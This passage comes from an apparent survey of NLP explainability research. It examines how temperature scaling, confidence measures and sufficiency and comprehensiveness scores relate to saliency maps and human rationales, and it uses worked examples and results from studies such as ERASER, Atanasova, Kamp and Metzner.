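An alternative is to keep softmax and correct its overconfidence, usually with temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommends as the simplest and often the most effective method. It divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature $T$, which practitioners choose so that the probabilities fit held-out labelled examples. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising the temperature increases the entropy of a classifier's predictions.

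Wallace and colleagues tried leave-one-out with temperature scaling and found that it did not improve the saliency maps. They reasoned that temperature scaling lowers confidence on both the full sentence and the shortened ones. When there are only two labels, we can show that it cannot change how the words rank in importance.

Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the predicted label minus the logit of the other label, and let $\Delta_i$ be the same difference after word $i$ is deleted. With $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, confidence in the original label is $\sigma(\Delta/T)$, and the score of word $i$ is

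$$g_i = \sigma(\Delta/T) - \sigma(\Delta_i/T)$$

The first term is the same for every word in the sentence. The second rises with $\Delta_i$ at any temperature, because $\sigma$ is an increasing function. The word whose deletion leaves the smallest gap therefore always ranks first, the next smallest second, and so on. Here are some invented values for the example review, with a gap of 2.94 for the full sentence:

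| Deleted word | Remaining gap | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| artful | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| intelligent | 1.73 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| film | 2.20 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The scores move closer together, so different words may pass a display threshold, but the order of the scores and their average precision stay the same.

With two labels, temperature scaling also preserves the order of texts by uncertainty. Entropy depends only on the size of the gap divided by $T$, and it falls as that ratio grows. Since all texts share one temperature, a text with a larger gap always has lower entropy. The ranks of average precision stay fixed too, so Spearman's ρ does not change, and temperature scaling will not produce a correlation between uncertainty and plausibility if the model shows none.

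The proof covers leave-one-out and the entropy of a single pass. It also covers gradients of the probability, since a new temperature multiplies all the gradients within one text by the same positive factor. Integrated Gradients sums gradients at many points between the baseline and the text. Temperature affects some points more than others, so it can change the order of the scores. It can also change the order of the entropies when several dropout passes are averaged. The proof doesn't cover conformity, because conformity doesn't depend on the logit gap, and two texts with the same gap can have very different neighbours.

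With three or more labels, neither order is guaranteed. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with logits of (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). Suppose a model originally predicted the first label for a text, and returns the first set of logits when one word is deleted and the second set when another is deleted. At a temperature of 1, the probability of that label is 0.576 without the first word and 0.512 without the second, so the second word is more important. At a temperature of 3, the probabilities are 0.411 and 0.428, so the first word is more important.

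Changing the temperature can also reverse which of two texts has the higher entropy. Suppose one text has logits of (8, 7.5, 0) and another has (3, 0, 0). At a temperature of 1, their entropies are 0.66 and 0.37 nats, so the first text is more uncertain. At a temperature of 2, the entropies are 0.74 and 0.83 nats, so the second text is more uncertain. The first text's entropy rises less because its prediction was already split between two labels, while the second text's prediction spreads from one label to all three.

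*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* argues that such swaps are rare because two confidence curves cross only at isolated temperatures. But the order can stay reversed after the crossing, so this doesn't show how often calibration changes a ranking. In a four-class test in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024), multiplying the logits by factors from 0.1 to 4 changed how well confidence and entropy identified the predictions to reject. ρ is therefore worth checking before and after calibration for tasks with three labels, such as SNLI.

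### Later work on calibration and saliency

Later studies found that calibration affects saliency maps, mostly in settings the two-label proof does not cover. In *Calibrate to Interpret*, Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) calibrated image classifiers with 100 or more classes. The maps changed most for methods that alter the image and measure how the output changes, and those maps also became more faithful and smoother. Scafarto and colleagues treat smoothness as a sign that a map is easier for people to read, but they did not compare the maps with regions people marked.

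Another weakness of ordinary temperature scaling is that practitioners fit it to complete inputs, while many saliency methods query the model on damaged ones. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, found that temperature scaling sometimes worsened calibration on damaged inputs. For one image model, the largest calibration error rose from 0.262 to 0.306. Their method, ReCalX, adjusts the temperature according to how much of the input is missing, and it reduced that error to 0.008. It also made the explanations more stable and better at finding important features. On one dataset of electricity prices, removing the three features ranked highest with ReCalX and then retraining the model raised its loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the three ranked highest without recalibration.

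Decker and colleagues worked with images and tables, not text, and did not measure plausibility. Their method also could not reorder leave-one-out scores in a two-label task. Every shortened sentence lacks exactly one word, so all of them would get the same temperature, and the proof still holds. For two-label text, their method could help only with explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP, which remove varying numbers of words at once.

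Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, address a different distortion, in which blanking out parts of an input can push predictions towards one class. They correct this with a linear function that can shift the logits as well as rescale them. This reduced the bias more than temperature scaling did, including for Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions when words were replaced by a placeholder. They show better explanations only for brain scans, so the effect on highlighted words remains open.

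### Better uncertainty can expose a shortcut

Wallace and colleagues also applied conformity to SNLI, the dataset of premises and hypotheses. Some words in SNLI hypotheses are strongly associated with one label regardless of the premise. Researchers call them annotation artifacts because they come from the habits of the people who wrote the sentences. Wallace and colleagues took the five strongest artifacts for each label from a list by Gururangan and colleagues, and calculated each artifact's average importance rank among the words of its input, where 1 is the most important.

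| Artifact | Associated label | Rank by conformity | Rank by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | contradiction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| no | contradiction | 2.53 | 5.74 |
| competition | neutral | 2.33 | 5.56 |
| tall | neutral | 1.09 | 2.61 |
| least | entailment | 2.22 | 4.41 |

Both methods put "nobody" first every time it appeared in a contradiction. Conformity ranked the other fourteen artifacts higher than confidence did, although the gap was small for some, such as "outdoors" (2.93 against 3.26).

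If the model relies on these words, conformity gives the more faithful map, though it may be the less plausible one. In one example, the premise describes a man in a blue shirt and the hypothesis is "a man is wearing a black shirt". The model wrongly predicts entailment, and conformity leave-one-out gives high importance to "wearing" rather than the colour. A person would point to "blue" and "black", so the map would match a human rationale poorly even though it shows what went wrong.

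Some artifacts are plausible reasons. When the premise is about two dogs at the edge of the ocean and the hypothesis is "the pets are sleeping on the grass", "sleeping" gets most of the importance, and many people would mark it too. The rankings alone don't prove that the model relies on the artifacts, since the list describes the dataset and not this particular model.

Work on BERT offers some support for using a model's nearest training examples, or neighbours, to find shortcuts. In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on 1,666 SNLI examples and looked up the neighbours of its mistakes. BERT wrongly labelled a pair about a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt as a contradiction, and the neighbours were mostly contradictions that mentioned colours. A saliency map from LIME independently highlighted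 the colour words. After training on additional sentences that people had edited to change the label, BERT got the pair right and no longer relied on the colours, but it learned a new association between "not" and contradiction. Pezeshkpour and Singh (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, later combined saliency maps with influential training examples.

Conformity can also be high when the model relies on a shortcut. Suppose nearly all training hypotheses with "nobody" are contradictions and the network represents them similarly. Almost all the neighbours of a new hypothesis with "nobody" will then be contradictions too, so conformity for that label will be high even if a person would need the premise to justify it.

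## What saliency scores reveal about confidence

Conformity and softmax measure confidence differently, but by either measure a classifier can be confident for a reason no person would give, or unsure even when its saliency scores highlight every word a person would mark. In a linear classifier, for example, each word adds a fixed amount to the logit gap between two labels. Confidence depends only on the sum of these contributions, while plausibility, measured by average precision, depends on their order. Neither the sum nor the order determines the other, so any link between uncertainty and plausibility has to come from the texts and the model.

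### Confidence as a sum, plausibility as an order

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) uses linear classifiers as a reference for the words that support or contradict a label. It multiplies a word's weight in the document by the classifier's coefficient for that word and the predicted label. A positive product supports the label and a negative one counts against it. If $c_i$ is the contribution of word $i$ to the gap in favour of the predicted label,

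$$\text{confidence} = \sigma\Big(\sum_i c_i\Big)$$

Here are three invented reviews of ten words each, all of which the classifier labels positive:

| Review | Contributions | Sum | Confidence | Words that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | "great" +2.0, "dreadful" −1.5, eight others 0 | 0.5 | 62% | both telling words |
| Bland | ten filler words at +0.05 each | 0.5 | 62% | none |
| Name-driven | an actor's name +4.0, nine others 0 | 4.0 | 98% | the name |

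The mixed and bland reviews have the same probabilities, and so the same entropy (0.66 nats), so the model's output can't show which of them has useful highlights. Average precision can reach 1 in the mixed review, while a random ranking of the words in the bland review would score 0.37 if a person had marked two of them. The model is most confident, at 98%, about the name-driven review, but the name is a spurious clue that happened to appear in favourable training reviews. If a person marked one other word in that review, average precision could be at most 0.5. If the name were replaced with "superb", the model's confidence would still be 98%, but the highlight would be perfect.

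Average precision also depends on whether words are ranked by signed or absolute scores, even when the model, text and human rationale stay the same. Suppose a person marked both "great" and "dreadful" in the mixed review. Ranking by absolute value puts these two words first and gives an average precision of 1.0. Ranking by signed value puts "great" first and "dreadful" last, which gives (1/1 + 2/10)/2 = 0.6.

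The plausibility score also depends on which label the map explains. If the correct label for the mixed review is negative, an annotator might mark only "dreadful". The model predicted "positive", and in a signed map for that label "dreadful" comes last, so average precision is 0.1. All the signs flip in a map for the correct label, which puts "dreadful" first and raises average precision to 1.0. Atanasova and colleagues calculate agreement with human rationales from the map for the correct label. A wrong and uncertain prediction can therefore get a perfect plausibility score, although a user who asks why the model chose "positive" would see the map for the positive label.

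A linear classifier can be confident without any contribution from the words, because it usually adds a constant, the intercept, to their sum. An intercept of 3 would raise confidence in the mixed review from 62% to 97% without changing the ranking of the words. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) describes a similar case in a language model. Texts in one class contained the name "John", and texts in the other had a random word in place of a first name, so only the presence of "John" determined the label. The task could be learned with perfect accuracy, but the saliency maps were flatter on average for texts without "John", since a map can't highlight a missing word. A linear classifier could solve this task with an intercept of 4 and a contribution of −8 for "John". It would be 98% confident in either class, but no word would contribute anything in texts without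 the name.

The correlation between uncertainty and highlight quality in a real dataset depends on which kinds of text are common. In a dataset of bland reviews and reviews with one strong, sensible word, the uncertain predictions would have worse highlights than the confident ones. They would have better highlights in a dataset of mixed and name-driven reviews if the words were ranked by absolute value.

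### Predicting confidence from saliency scores

Atanasova and colleagues argue that an unsure model has found no strong indication of any label. This fits the bland review but not the mixed one. They tested the argument with confidence indication, a measure of how accurately the saliency scores predict the model's confidence.

A saliency method can score each word once for every label. With two labels, the saliency distance is the word's score for the predicted label $k$ minus its score for the other label $k'$, summed over the text:

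$$SD = \sum_j \left(s_{j,k} - s_{j,k'}\right)$$

With more than two labels, the method records the largest, smallest and average difference between the predicted label and the others. A logistic regression, a simple model that outputs a probability, then predicts the classifier's confidence from these differences. The score is the mean absolute error, so 0.07 means the predictions are off by seven percentage points on average.

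In the three invented reviews, this error could be zero. InputXGradient would give "great" a difference of +2.0 and "dreadful" one of −1.5. The saliency distance would be 0.5, which the logistic function converts to exactly the model's confidence, 62%. It would also recover the confidence for the bland and name-driven reviews, so saliency scores can reveal the model's confidence perfectly even when they rank the wrong words first.

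Atanasova and colleagues trained five copies each of a CNN, an LSTM and BERT, from different random starting points, on e-SNLI, Movie Reviews and a collection of tweets labelled by sentiment. BERT was the most accurate, with F1 scores of 0.89, 0.86 and 0.78 on the three test sets. The Movie Reviews test set has only 199 texts, compared with 9,824 in e-SNLI and 2,748 in the tweets.

BERT's confidence was nearly always very high, so the regression tended to predict the average whatever the saliency scores were. On e-SNLI, even random scores gave an error of only 0.087, against 0.068 for LIME, the best method. To correct for this, Atanasova and colleagues repeated low-confidence examples in the regression's training data until each tenth of the confidence scale had the same number of examples. The table shows the errors after this balancing, along with mean average precision against the human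 rationales. For the gradient methods, it shows the version that scores each word by the L2 norm of its values.

| Method (BERT) | Agreement: e-SNLI | Agreement: reviews | Agreement: tweets | Error: e-SNLI | Error: reviews | Error: tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 | 0.276 | 0.160 | 0.260 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.511 | 0.168 | 0.716 | 0.158 | 0.120 | 0.169 |
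| LIME | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.745 | 0.136 | 0.184 | 0.232 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 | 0.091 | 0.710 | 0.224 | 0.196 | 0.247 |
| Plain gradient | 0.615 | 0.188 | 0.726 | 0.259 | 0.195 | 0.255 |
| InputXGradient | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 | 0.258 | 0.193 | 0.252 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.615 | 0.189 | 0.726 | 0.258 | 0.192 | 0.261 |

The words InputXGradient highlighted matched human reasons best on all three datasets, but its scores were among the weaker indicators of confidence. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that, across the three kinds of network, sampled Shapley values, LIME and occlusion predicted confidence best, while gradient methods did best on most other properties. With BERT on e-SNLI, for example, InputXGradient scored 37 for faithfulness and LIME scored 48, where lower is better.

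On confidence, sampled Shapley values did clearly better than the gradient methods on all three datasets, but occlusion had only a small advantage on tweets and none on film reviews. The random scores are a rough baseline because there is only one random result per dataset for all three kinds of network, and the error depends on how each network's confidence is distributed. The film review results are therefore not enough to conclude that most methods did worse than chance.

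The perturbation methods succeed partly because they calculate saliency from changes in the model's confidence, which is why Atanasova and colleagues expected them to. LIME removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. A Shapley value is the average change in the output when a word is added to different subsets of the other words. In the mixed review, adding "great" to an empty text raises confidence in "positive" from 0.50 to 0.88, and adding it to "dreadful" raises it from 0.18 to 0.62. The average increase is 0.41. The same calculation gives −0.29 for "dreadful", and the two values sum to 0.12, which is the difference between 0.62 and 0.50. Exact Shapley values always add up in this way, so they must carry information about confidence even if their ranking of the words makes no sense to people.

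Losing the sign of the scores may explain part of the gradient methods' weakness. Averaging a word's InputXGradient values distinguishes support from opposition, while taking their length makes every score positive. With the CNN on e-SNLI, averaging gave a balanced error of 0.153 and an agreement of 0.435, while taking the length gave 0.225 and 0.580. Discarding the sign made the map more plausible but less informative about confidence, as the example of "great" and "dreadful" would suggest. The same trade-off appeared on tweets, but on film reviews averaging more than halved the error (0.071 against 0.160) and gave slightly better agreement. For BERT, the two versions had similar errors on all three datasets.

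All of these results compare saliency methods with one another, so they don't show whether the highlights were worse when BERT was unsure of a text than when it was sure. InputXGradient could have the best average agreement and still highlight better on texts where BERT was sure, on texts where it was unsure, or equally well on both. The study's two measures also use different saliency maps when a prediction is wrong, because agreement uses the map for the correct label and confidence indication uses the map for the predicted label.

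Comparisons between networks don't settle the matter either. Atanasova and colleagues' results for tweets contradict their suggestion that better models agree more with people, which they based on BERT scoring highest for both performance and agreement. On tweets, the CNN had a lower F1 score than BERT (0.73 against 0.78), but its best agreement with people was higher (0.816 against 0.774). On e-SNLI, the LSTM was more accurate than the CNN but agreed less with people (0.511 against 0.600).

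*Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (Atanasova, 2022) uses confidence indication, originally a test of explanations, as a training signal for models that select sentences as explanations. This training encourages explanations that reflect how sure the model is, which is useful in itself, but the linear example shows that it may not make them more plausible.

### Words that lower confidence

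Saliency maps usually draw attention to the highest-scoring words, but Chen, Du and Ji (2022), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations*, looked at the lowest-scoring ones, which count against the predicted label. Their main example is a film review that a model correctly labels positive with 69% confidence. Removing the two lowest-scoring words, "dreadful" and "hard", raises confidence to 93%. In the mixed review above, deleting "dreadful" would raise confidence from 62% to 88%.

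They call the top-scoring words important words, which explain the label, and the bottom-scoring ones uncertain words, which explain the lack of confidence. They scored the words with leave-one-out and with Shapley values estimated from 200 random subsets per word. They tested both methods on BERT and RoBERTa, using film reviews, Wikipedia comments (toxic or not) and tweets by US senators (Democratic or Republican). They first calibrated the models with temperature scaling, which reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 8.45 to 2.85 percentage points for BERT on film reviews.

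Chen and colleagues then removed the lowest-scoring words from 1,000 test texts per dataset, ten words from each film review and five from each comment or tweet. Average confidence rose, and it generally rose more when the words were chosen by Shapley values than by leave-one-out. This test is somewhat circular, because both methods choose words by measuring how confidence changes when words are removed, but it does show that the effect holds when several words are removed together.

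A rise in confidence also doesn't prove that the deleted words were evidence for the other label, as input reduction showed. Higher confidence doesn't mean a better prediction either. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, RoBERTa gives the label "nontoxic", with 71% confidence, to a comment that opens with a crude insult. Removing two uncertain words raises the confidence to 94%, although many readers would call the comment toxic.

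The words themselves provide better evidence. Chen and colleagues measured how strongly each word was associated with each label, both among the important words and among the uncertain ones. For RoBERTa on film reviews, "great" was a typical important word for positive predictions and "bad" for negative ones. Each word lowered confidence when the model predicted the opposite label, as when "great" appeared in a review it labelled negative.

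This suggests how uncertainty could accompany more plausible highlights, contrary to the usual expectation. A review that praises the acting and condemns the script contains two sets of relevant words. The model's uncertainty may come from detecting both, and a person asked to mark the decisive words might choose the same ones. The highlights can then be highly plausible, especially if the map ignores sign. This could contribute to the positive correlations between uncertainty and plausibility that Marjanović and colleagues found on tweets, though Chen and colleagues did not compare their maps with human rationales.

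The lists of uncertain words for film reviews also include less sensible ones, such as "movie", "this", "and" and "first", and the leave-one-out lists have even more of these. Negations are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues observe that "not" and "no" often lower confidence but aren't among the top important words, and suggest that the model may not use them to make predictions. But their longer list for the same model includes "no" among the ten words most associated with negative predictions.

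Unfamiliar wording can also lower confidence, even without any conflict. *CUE* (2023) identifies the words that make a text classifier uncertain, such as the phrase "itchy trigger finger" in an emotion classification task. Replacing such phrases with more common words made the prediction more confident. A person who understood the idiom might mark it as the reason for the label, but the classifier apparently hasn't learned what it means.

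### What people make of evidence on both sides

Chen and colleagues also tested their explanations on crowd workers. They used 30 texts for each model and dataset, and showed each explanation to five workers. Workers first saw the text with its important words highlighted and guessed the model's label. They then saw the model's prediction and confidence, and judged whether removing the uncertain words would raise that confidence.

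| Model and task | Label, leave-one-out (%) | Confidence change, leave-one-out (%) | Label, Shapley (%) | Confidence change, Shapley (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 63.33 | 86.67 | 67.50 | 87.50 |
| BERT, toxic comments | 60.00 | 86.67 | 86.67 | 90.00 |
| BERT, senators' tweets | 66.67 | 83.33 | 82.50 | 75.00 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 66.67 | 83.33 | 80.00 | 86.67 |
| RoBERTa, toxic comments | 80.00 | 83.33 | 80.00 | 86.67 |
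| RoBERTa, senators' tweets | 63.33 | 60.00 | 75.00 | 65.00 |

People did better on the confidence question in nine of the twelve comparisons, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that they understand uncertain words better than important ones. But the questions are not equally hard. The uncertain words were chosen because the model's confidence rises when they are removed, so the right answer was presumably "yes" nearly every time, and a worker who always agreed would have scored very well. This problem doesn't affect the preference result, in which 71% of the evaluators wanted to see uncertain words in addition to important ones.

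In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) tested whether seeing the evidence for and against an uncertain prediction helps people correct it. They used texts that a CNN had classified with a confidence below 0.7, half of them wrongly. Participants saw the predicted label, the probabilities and up to three pieces of evidence for and against the prediction, but not the text itself. They then chose the label they thought was correct and said whether they were confident. Scores ran from −1 for a confident mistake to 1 for a confident correct answer, so a person who always accepted the model's label with equal confidence would average zero.

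LIME scored 0.02 on Amazon product reviews and −0.02 on abstracts of scientific papers, no better than randomly chosen words. On the product reviews, it averaged 0.50 when the model was right and −0.45 when it was wrong, so people seem to have mostly followed the model. With predictions above 0.9, LIME scored 0.69 and 0.70, but that task was easier because participants only had to guess the label the model had predicted.

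Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni argue that LIME did badly on the uncertain texts because it highlighted plausible evidence for both labels, which left people undecided. Plausible highlights can therefore do little to help people choose between labels. Single words also lose their context. In a review of a kitchen tool that the CNN classified as positive with a confidence of 0.514, LIME listed "comfortably" as evidence for the prediction, although the customer had written that the handles "didn't fit comfortably".

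Short phrases sometimes worked better. The CNN labelled one computer science abstract as physics, with a probability of 0.48, and gave computer science 0.07. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network to the words, listed phrases about bandit problems and policy gradients as evidence for physics. Both are topics in machine learning, and a participant used the phrases to choose computer science with high confidence. The prediction was uncertain and wrong, but the highlights contained the reasons a person would give for the correct label.

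To judge whether low confidence should count against the highlights, a user would need to know whether the model had found conflicting evidence or hardly any. The absolute contributions add up to 3.5 in the mixed review and 0.5 in the bland one. *Signed Evidence Flow* (2026) develops a measure of conflict between positive and negative evidence that could separate such cases. Its experiments use tables of data, and it proposes text classification as an extension. A large total doesn't guarantee sensible highlights, though, since the actor's name alone contributes 4.0.

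Fact-checking has a related problem when documents disagree about a claim. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) presents CLUE, which finds passages that agree or conflict and uses them to explain the model's uncertainty in writing. In tests with three language models and two datasets, its explanations reflected the models' uncertainty more faithfully than explanations generated without the identified passages. Human raters also found them more helpful and less redundant.

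## Confidence when the model sees only the human rationale

Researchers can also use human rationales without a saliency map, by showing the model only the words people marked and checking whether its confidence in the label holds. If its confidence drops sharply, the model seems to have relied on something that people did not mark.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Many studies use the two measures from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that give rationales. Sufficiency is the fall in confidence when only the rationale remains, and comprehensiveness is the fall when only the rest of the text remains. With $p_j(x)$ for the probability of label $j$ given the full text $x$, and $r$ for the rationale,

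$$\text{suff} = p_j(x) - p_j(r) \qquad\qquad \text{comp} = p_j(x) - p_j(x \setminus r)$$

A good rationale should have a sufficiency near zero and a high comprehensiveness. Here are both measures for the three invented reviews from the previous section, which a linear classifier labels positive:

| Review | Words the annotator marked | Full text | Marked words only | Other words only | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
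|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | "great" | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.18 | −0.26 | 0.44 |
| Bland | two filler words | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Name-driven | one word with no influence | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

Sufficiency is negative in the mixed review because removing the context also removes "dreadful". *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) gives a real example from the SST film reviews. The model assigns "positive" a higher probability when given "the greatest family-oriented" alone than when given the whole sentence.

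A good (low) sufficiency score shows that the model can use the marked words, but not that it relied on them. Suppose the actor's name adds 5 to the model's logit for a positive review, "superb" adds 3, and the annotator marked only "superb". Confidence is almost 1.00 with both words and 0.95 with "superb" alone, so sufficiency is only 0.05. A saliency map would rank the name first, giving an average precision of 0.5.

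The score also depends on the model's confidence when it sees the full text. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.90 when it sees only the rationale. Sufficiency is then 0.08 if its confidence on the full text was 0.98, but −0.28 if it was 0.62. The rationale supports the label equally well in both cases, but the uncertain prediction gets the lower score. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) notes that the two measures depend on this full-text confidence in opposite directions. It also describes a way to inflate both scores by manipulating confidence, without changing the original predictions or explanations. Any correlation between uncertainty and sufficiency therefore comes partly from the formula.

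### Do sufficient rationales help a model learn?

Kamp and colleagues tested whether sufficiency identifies the rationales that a model can learn from. Their six datasets covered arguments, film reviews, hate speech, inference between sentences, grammatical phrases and named entities. They split some of these by topic, annotator agreement or type of phrase, which gave 14 tasks. They trained four models with 110 to 160 million parameters: BERT, the newer ModernBERT, and Pythia and GPT-Neo, which read text only from left to right.

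In the token-classification test, a model learned to predict which tokens annotators had marked. Kamp and colleagues divided its F1 score by the F1 score of a baseline that gives every token the more common label. They expected the tokens in sufficient rationales to be easier to identify.

Rationale-based training added a penalty to the normal training loss for differences between the human marks and the last layer's attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each token when it processes the others. For a token with attention weight $w$, the penalty is $-\log w$ if annotators marked the token and $-\log(1-w)$ if they did not, so the penalty is lowest when attention is high on marked tokens and low on the rest.

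The model saw the marks only during training. Kamp and colleagues then divided its F1 score on ordinary test texts by that of the same model trained without rationales. In both tests, a ratio above 1 is an improvement. The table shows some of the results:

| Task | BERT, finding marked tokens | BERT, rationale training | ModernBERT, finding marked tokens | ModernBERT, rationale training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
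| Arguments on new topics | 1.57 | 1.14 | 1.86 | 0.97 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1.03 |
| Hate speech, words any annotator marked | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| e-SNLI | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.98 |
| Organisation names | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

Rationale training raised the average score in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task, but the 95% confidence interval was entirely above 1 in only 10 of them. BERT's largest gain was on arguments about new topics, where F1 rose from 0.69 to about 0.79.

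Across the six datasets, sufficiency did not significantly predict BERT's success at finding marked tokens (rank correlation 0.14) or its gain from rationale training (−0.49, p = 0.33). The second correlation is in the expected direction, but with only six datasets, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so this comparison could easily miss a real link. Kamp and colleagues also found no correlation on individual texts between sufficiency and how well BERT or Pythia identified the marked tokens. This is better evidence, although they checked only two tasks per model.

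They also found that models tended to classify correctly the texts with the worst sufficiency. On arguments about new topics, BERT with rationale training correctly classified 95% of the texts in the top tenth, where confidence had fallen most, and 33% of those in the bottom tenth. They conclude that the measure mainly captures the influence of the unmarked words, and suggest calling it "contextual impact".

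Much of this pattern follows from the formula, however, because Kamp and colleagues use the probability of the correct label. With two labels, that probability can fall by more than 0.5 only if it started above 0.5, meaning the model classified the full text correctly. It can rise by more than 0.5 only if the model misclassified the full text. They report these same thresholds for BERT on this task. This built-in relationship could also hide a modest tendency for sufficient rationales to accompany correct predictions.

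The score also depends on the model and the annotation. Average sufficiency was mostly positive for BERT and mostly negative for ModernBERT on the same datasets. On hate speech, all four models had lower scores when the rationale included every word marked by any annotator rather than only the words marked by all of them. Kamp and colleagues interpret this as a sign that disputed words carry useful information. Some of the improvement is expected, though, because a longer rationale keeps more of the text.

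### Training attention to match human marks

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, also trained BERT's attention on human rationales, using the HateXplain posts. They supervised a single attention head, one of several that work in parallel in each layer, and treated its most heavily weighted words as the model's explanation. The comparison figures for ordinary BERT come from an earlier study:

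| Measure | Ordinary BERT attention | Supervised attention |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale overlap (IoU F1) | 0.130 | 0.539 |
| Token F1 | 0.497 | 0.651 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.778 | 0.753 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency | 0.057 | −0.013 |

The overlap score counts a match when the words that both the model and the annotators selected make up more than half of the words that either selected. This score rose sharply, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the words are ranked, much as average precision does, was slightly lower than for ordinary BERT. The large gain in plausibility therefore depends on choosing a cut-off. Comprehensiveness did not improve either, so it gives no evidence that the more human-like highlights were more faithful.

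Eilertsen and colleagues explain the negative sufficiency score of −0.013 by saying that the context no longer distracts the model. But the score is very close to zero, and its standard deviation across five training runs is 0.012, so the simpler reading is that average confidence hardly changed. A similar model for Portuguese scored −0.036. Eilertsen and colleagues also say that negative values are common among attention-based methods, although four of the five other attention-based results in their HateXplain comparison are positive.

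These sufficiency scores test the words the model's attention highlighted, not the words people marked. Annotators had marked 94% of the highlighted tokens, but the model highlighted only 58% of the tokens they marked, so the test resembles showing the model part of a human rationale.

In one of their examples, annotators labelled a post comparing refugees to rabid foxes as hate speech, but BERT classified it as merely offensive, with probabilities of 0.90 for "offensive" and 0.07 for "hate speech". With supervised attention, BERT made the same mistake, but the probabilities were 0.60 and 0.39. Entropy rose from 0.38 to 0.75 nats, while attention moved from neutral words to the comparison the annotators had marked. Here the more uncertain model had the more plausible highlights, but this is a single example chosen to illustrate the method.

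### Filtering clinical rationales

If sufficiency measured the quality of a rationale, discarding insufficient rationales should improve training. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, tried this with cancer pathology reports. Their models predicted in which of 69 body sites a cancer had started. The researchers added human rationales to the training set as separate short examples and compared the effect with that of adding the same number of new reports.

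They used a reversed scale on which 1 means no loss of confidence. The lenient filter kept rationales that scored above 0.2, where confidence had fallen by less than 0.8, and the strict filter kept those above 0.817, where it had fallen by less than 0.183. The table gives macro F1, which counts rare and common cancer sites equally, for a transformer pretrained on medical text and a version of it with an extra attention mechanism for phrases.

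| Training data | Basic model | Model with phrase attention |
|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 0.567 | 0.597 |
| Reports and all 96,679 rationales | 0.571 | 0.617 |
| Reports and 94,176 rationales (lenient filter) | 0.586 | 0.620 |
| Reports and 80,950 rationales (strict filter) | 0.580 | 0.610 |
| Reports and 96,679 further reports | 0.611 | 0.625 |

The strict filter did worse than the lenient one in both models, and in the second model it also did worse than no filter. New reports were better than rationales in every comparison. When Metzner and colleagues added only 100 to 1,000 rationales for a cancer site, filtering had no consistent effect.

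One likely reason is that the filter partly selects for common cancers. The strict filter kept 95% of the rationales for breast cancer, the most common site, but only 70% of those for pancreatic cancer. Sufficiency was also better for sites with more training reports. Metzner and colleagues attribute this to greater model confidence rather than better annotation.

The reports were also an unusual sample. An automatic system had first coded them with high confidence. Specialists then reviewed about a tenth of its output and marked words when they disagreed with the system's top diagnosis. The rationales therefore come largely from reports that the system coded confidently but wrongly, so the results might differ on ordinary reports.

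Metzner and colleagues also trained models on the rationales alone and on the reports without them. The model with phrase attention reached 78.0% accuracy with only the rationales and 90.0% without them, the same as with full reports. The rationales made up only about 4% of a report, and the remaining text evidently contained enough information to replace them in most cases. Macro F1 fell from 0.597 to 0.579 without the rationales, so they mattered somewhat more for rare cancers. The rationale-only model was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on short excerpts but had to classify full reports.

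### Missing evidence or unfamiliar input?

In the sufficiency test, a model trained on complete texts receives only a few disconnected words. Its confidence may fall because the input looks unfamiliar, even if those words contain all the evidence a person needs. Confidence can also stay high on unfamiliar input without justification, as it did on the meaningless fragments produced by input reduction.

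*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) describes a pair of sentences in which a man "sits" on a couch in one and is "laying" down on it in the other. A person can see the contradiction from those two words alone, but the model's confidence fell by 0.998 when it saw only those words. Carton and colleagues suggest that the model had not learned how the words are related, though the strange two-word input could also have caused the drop.

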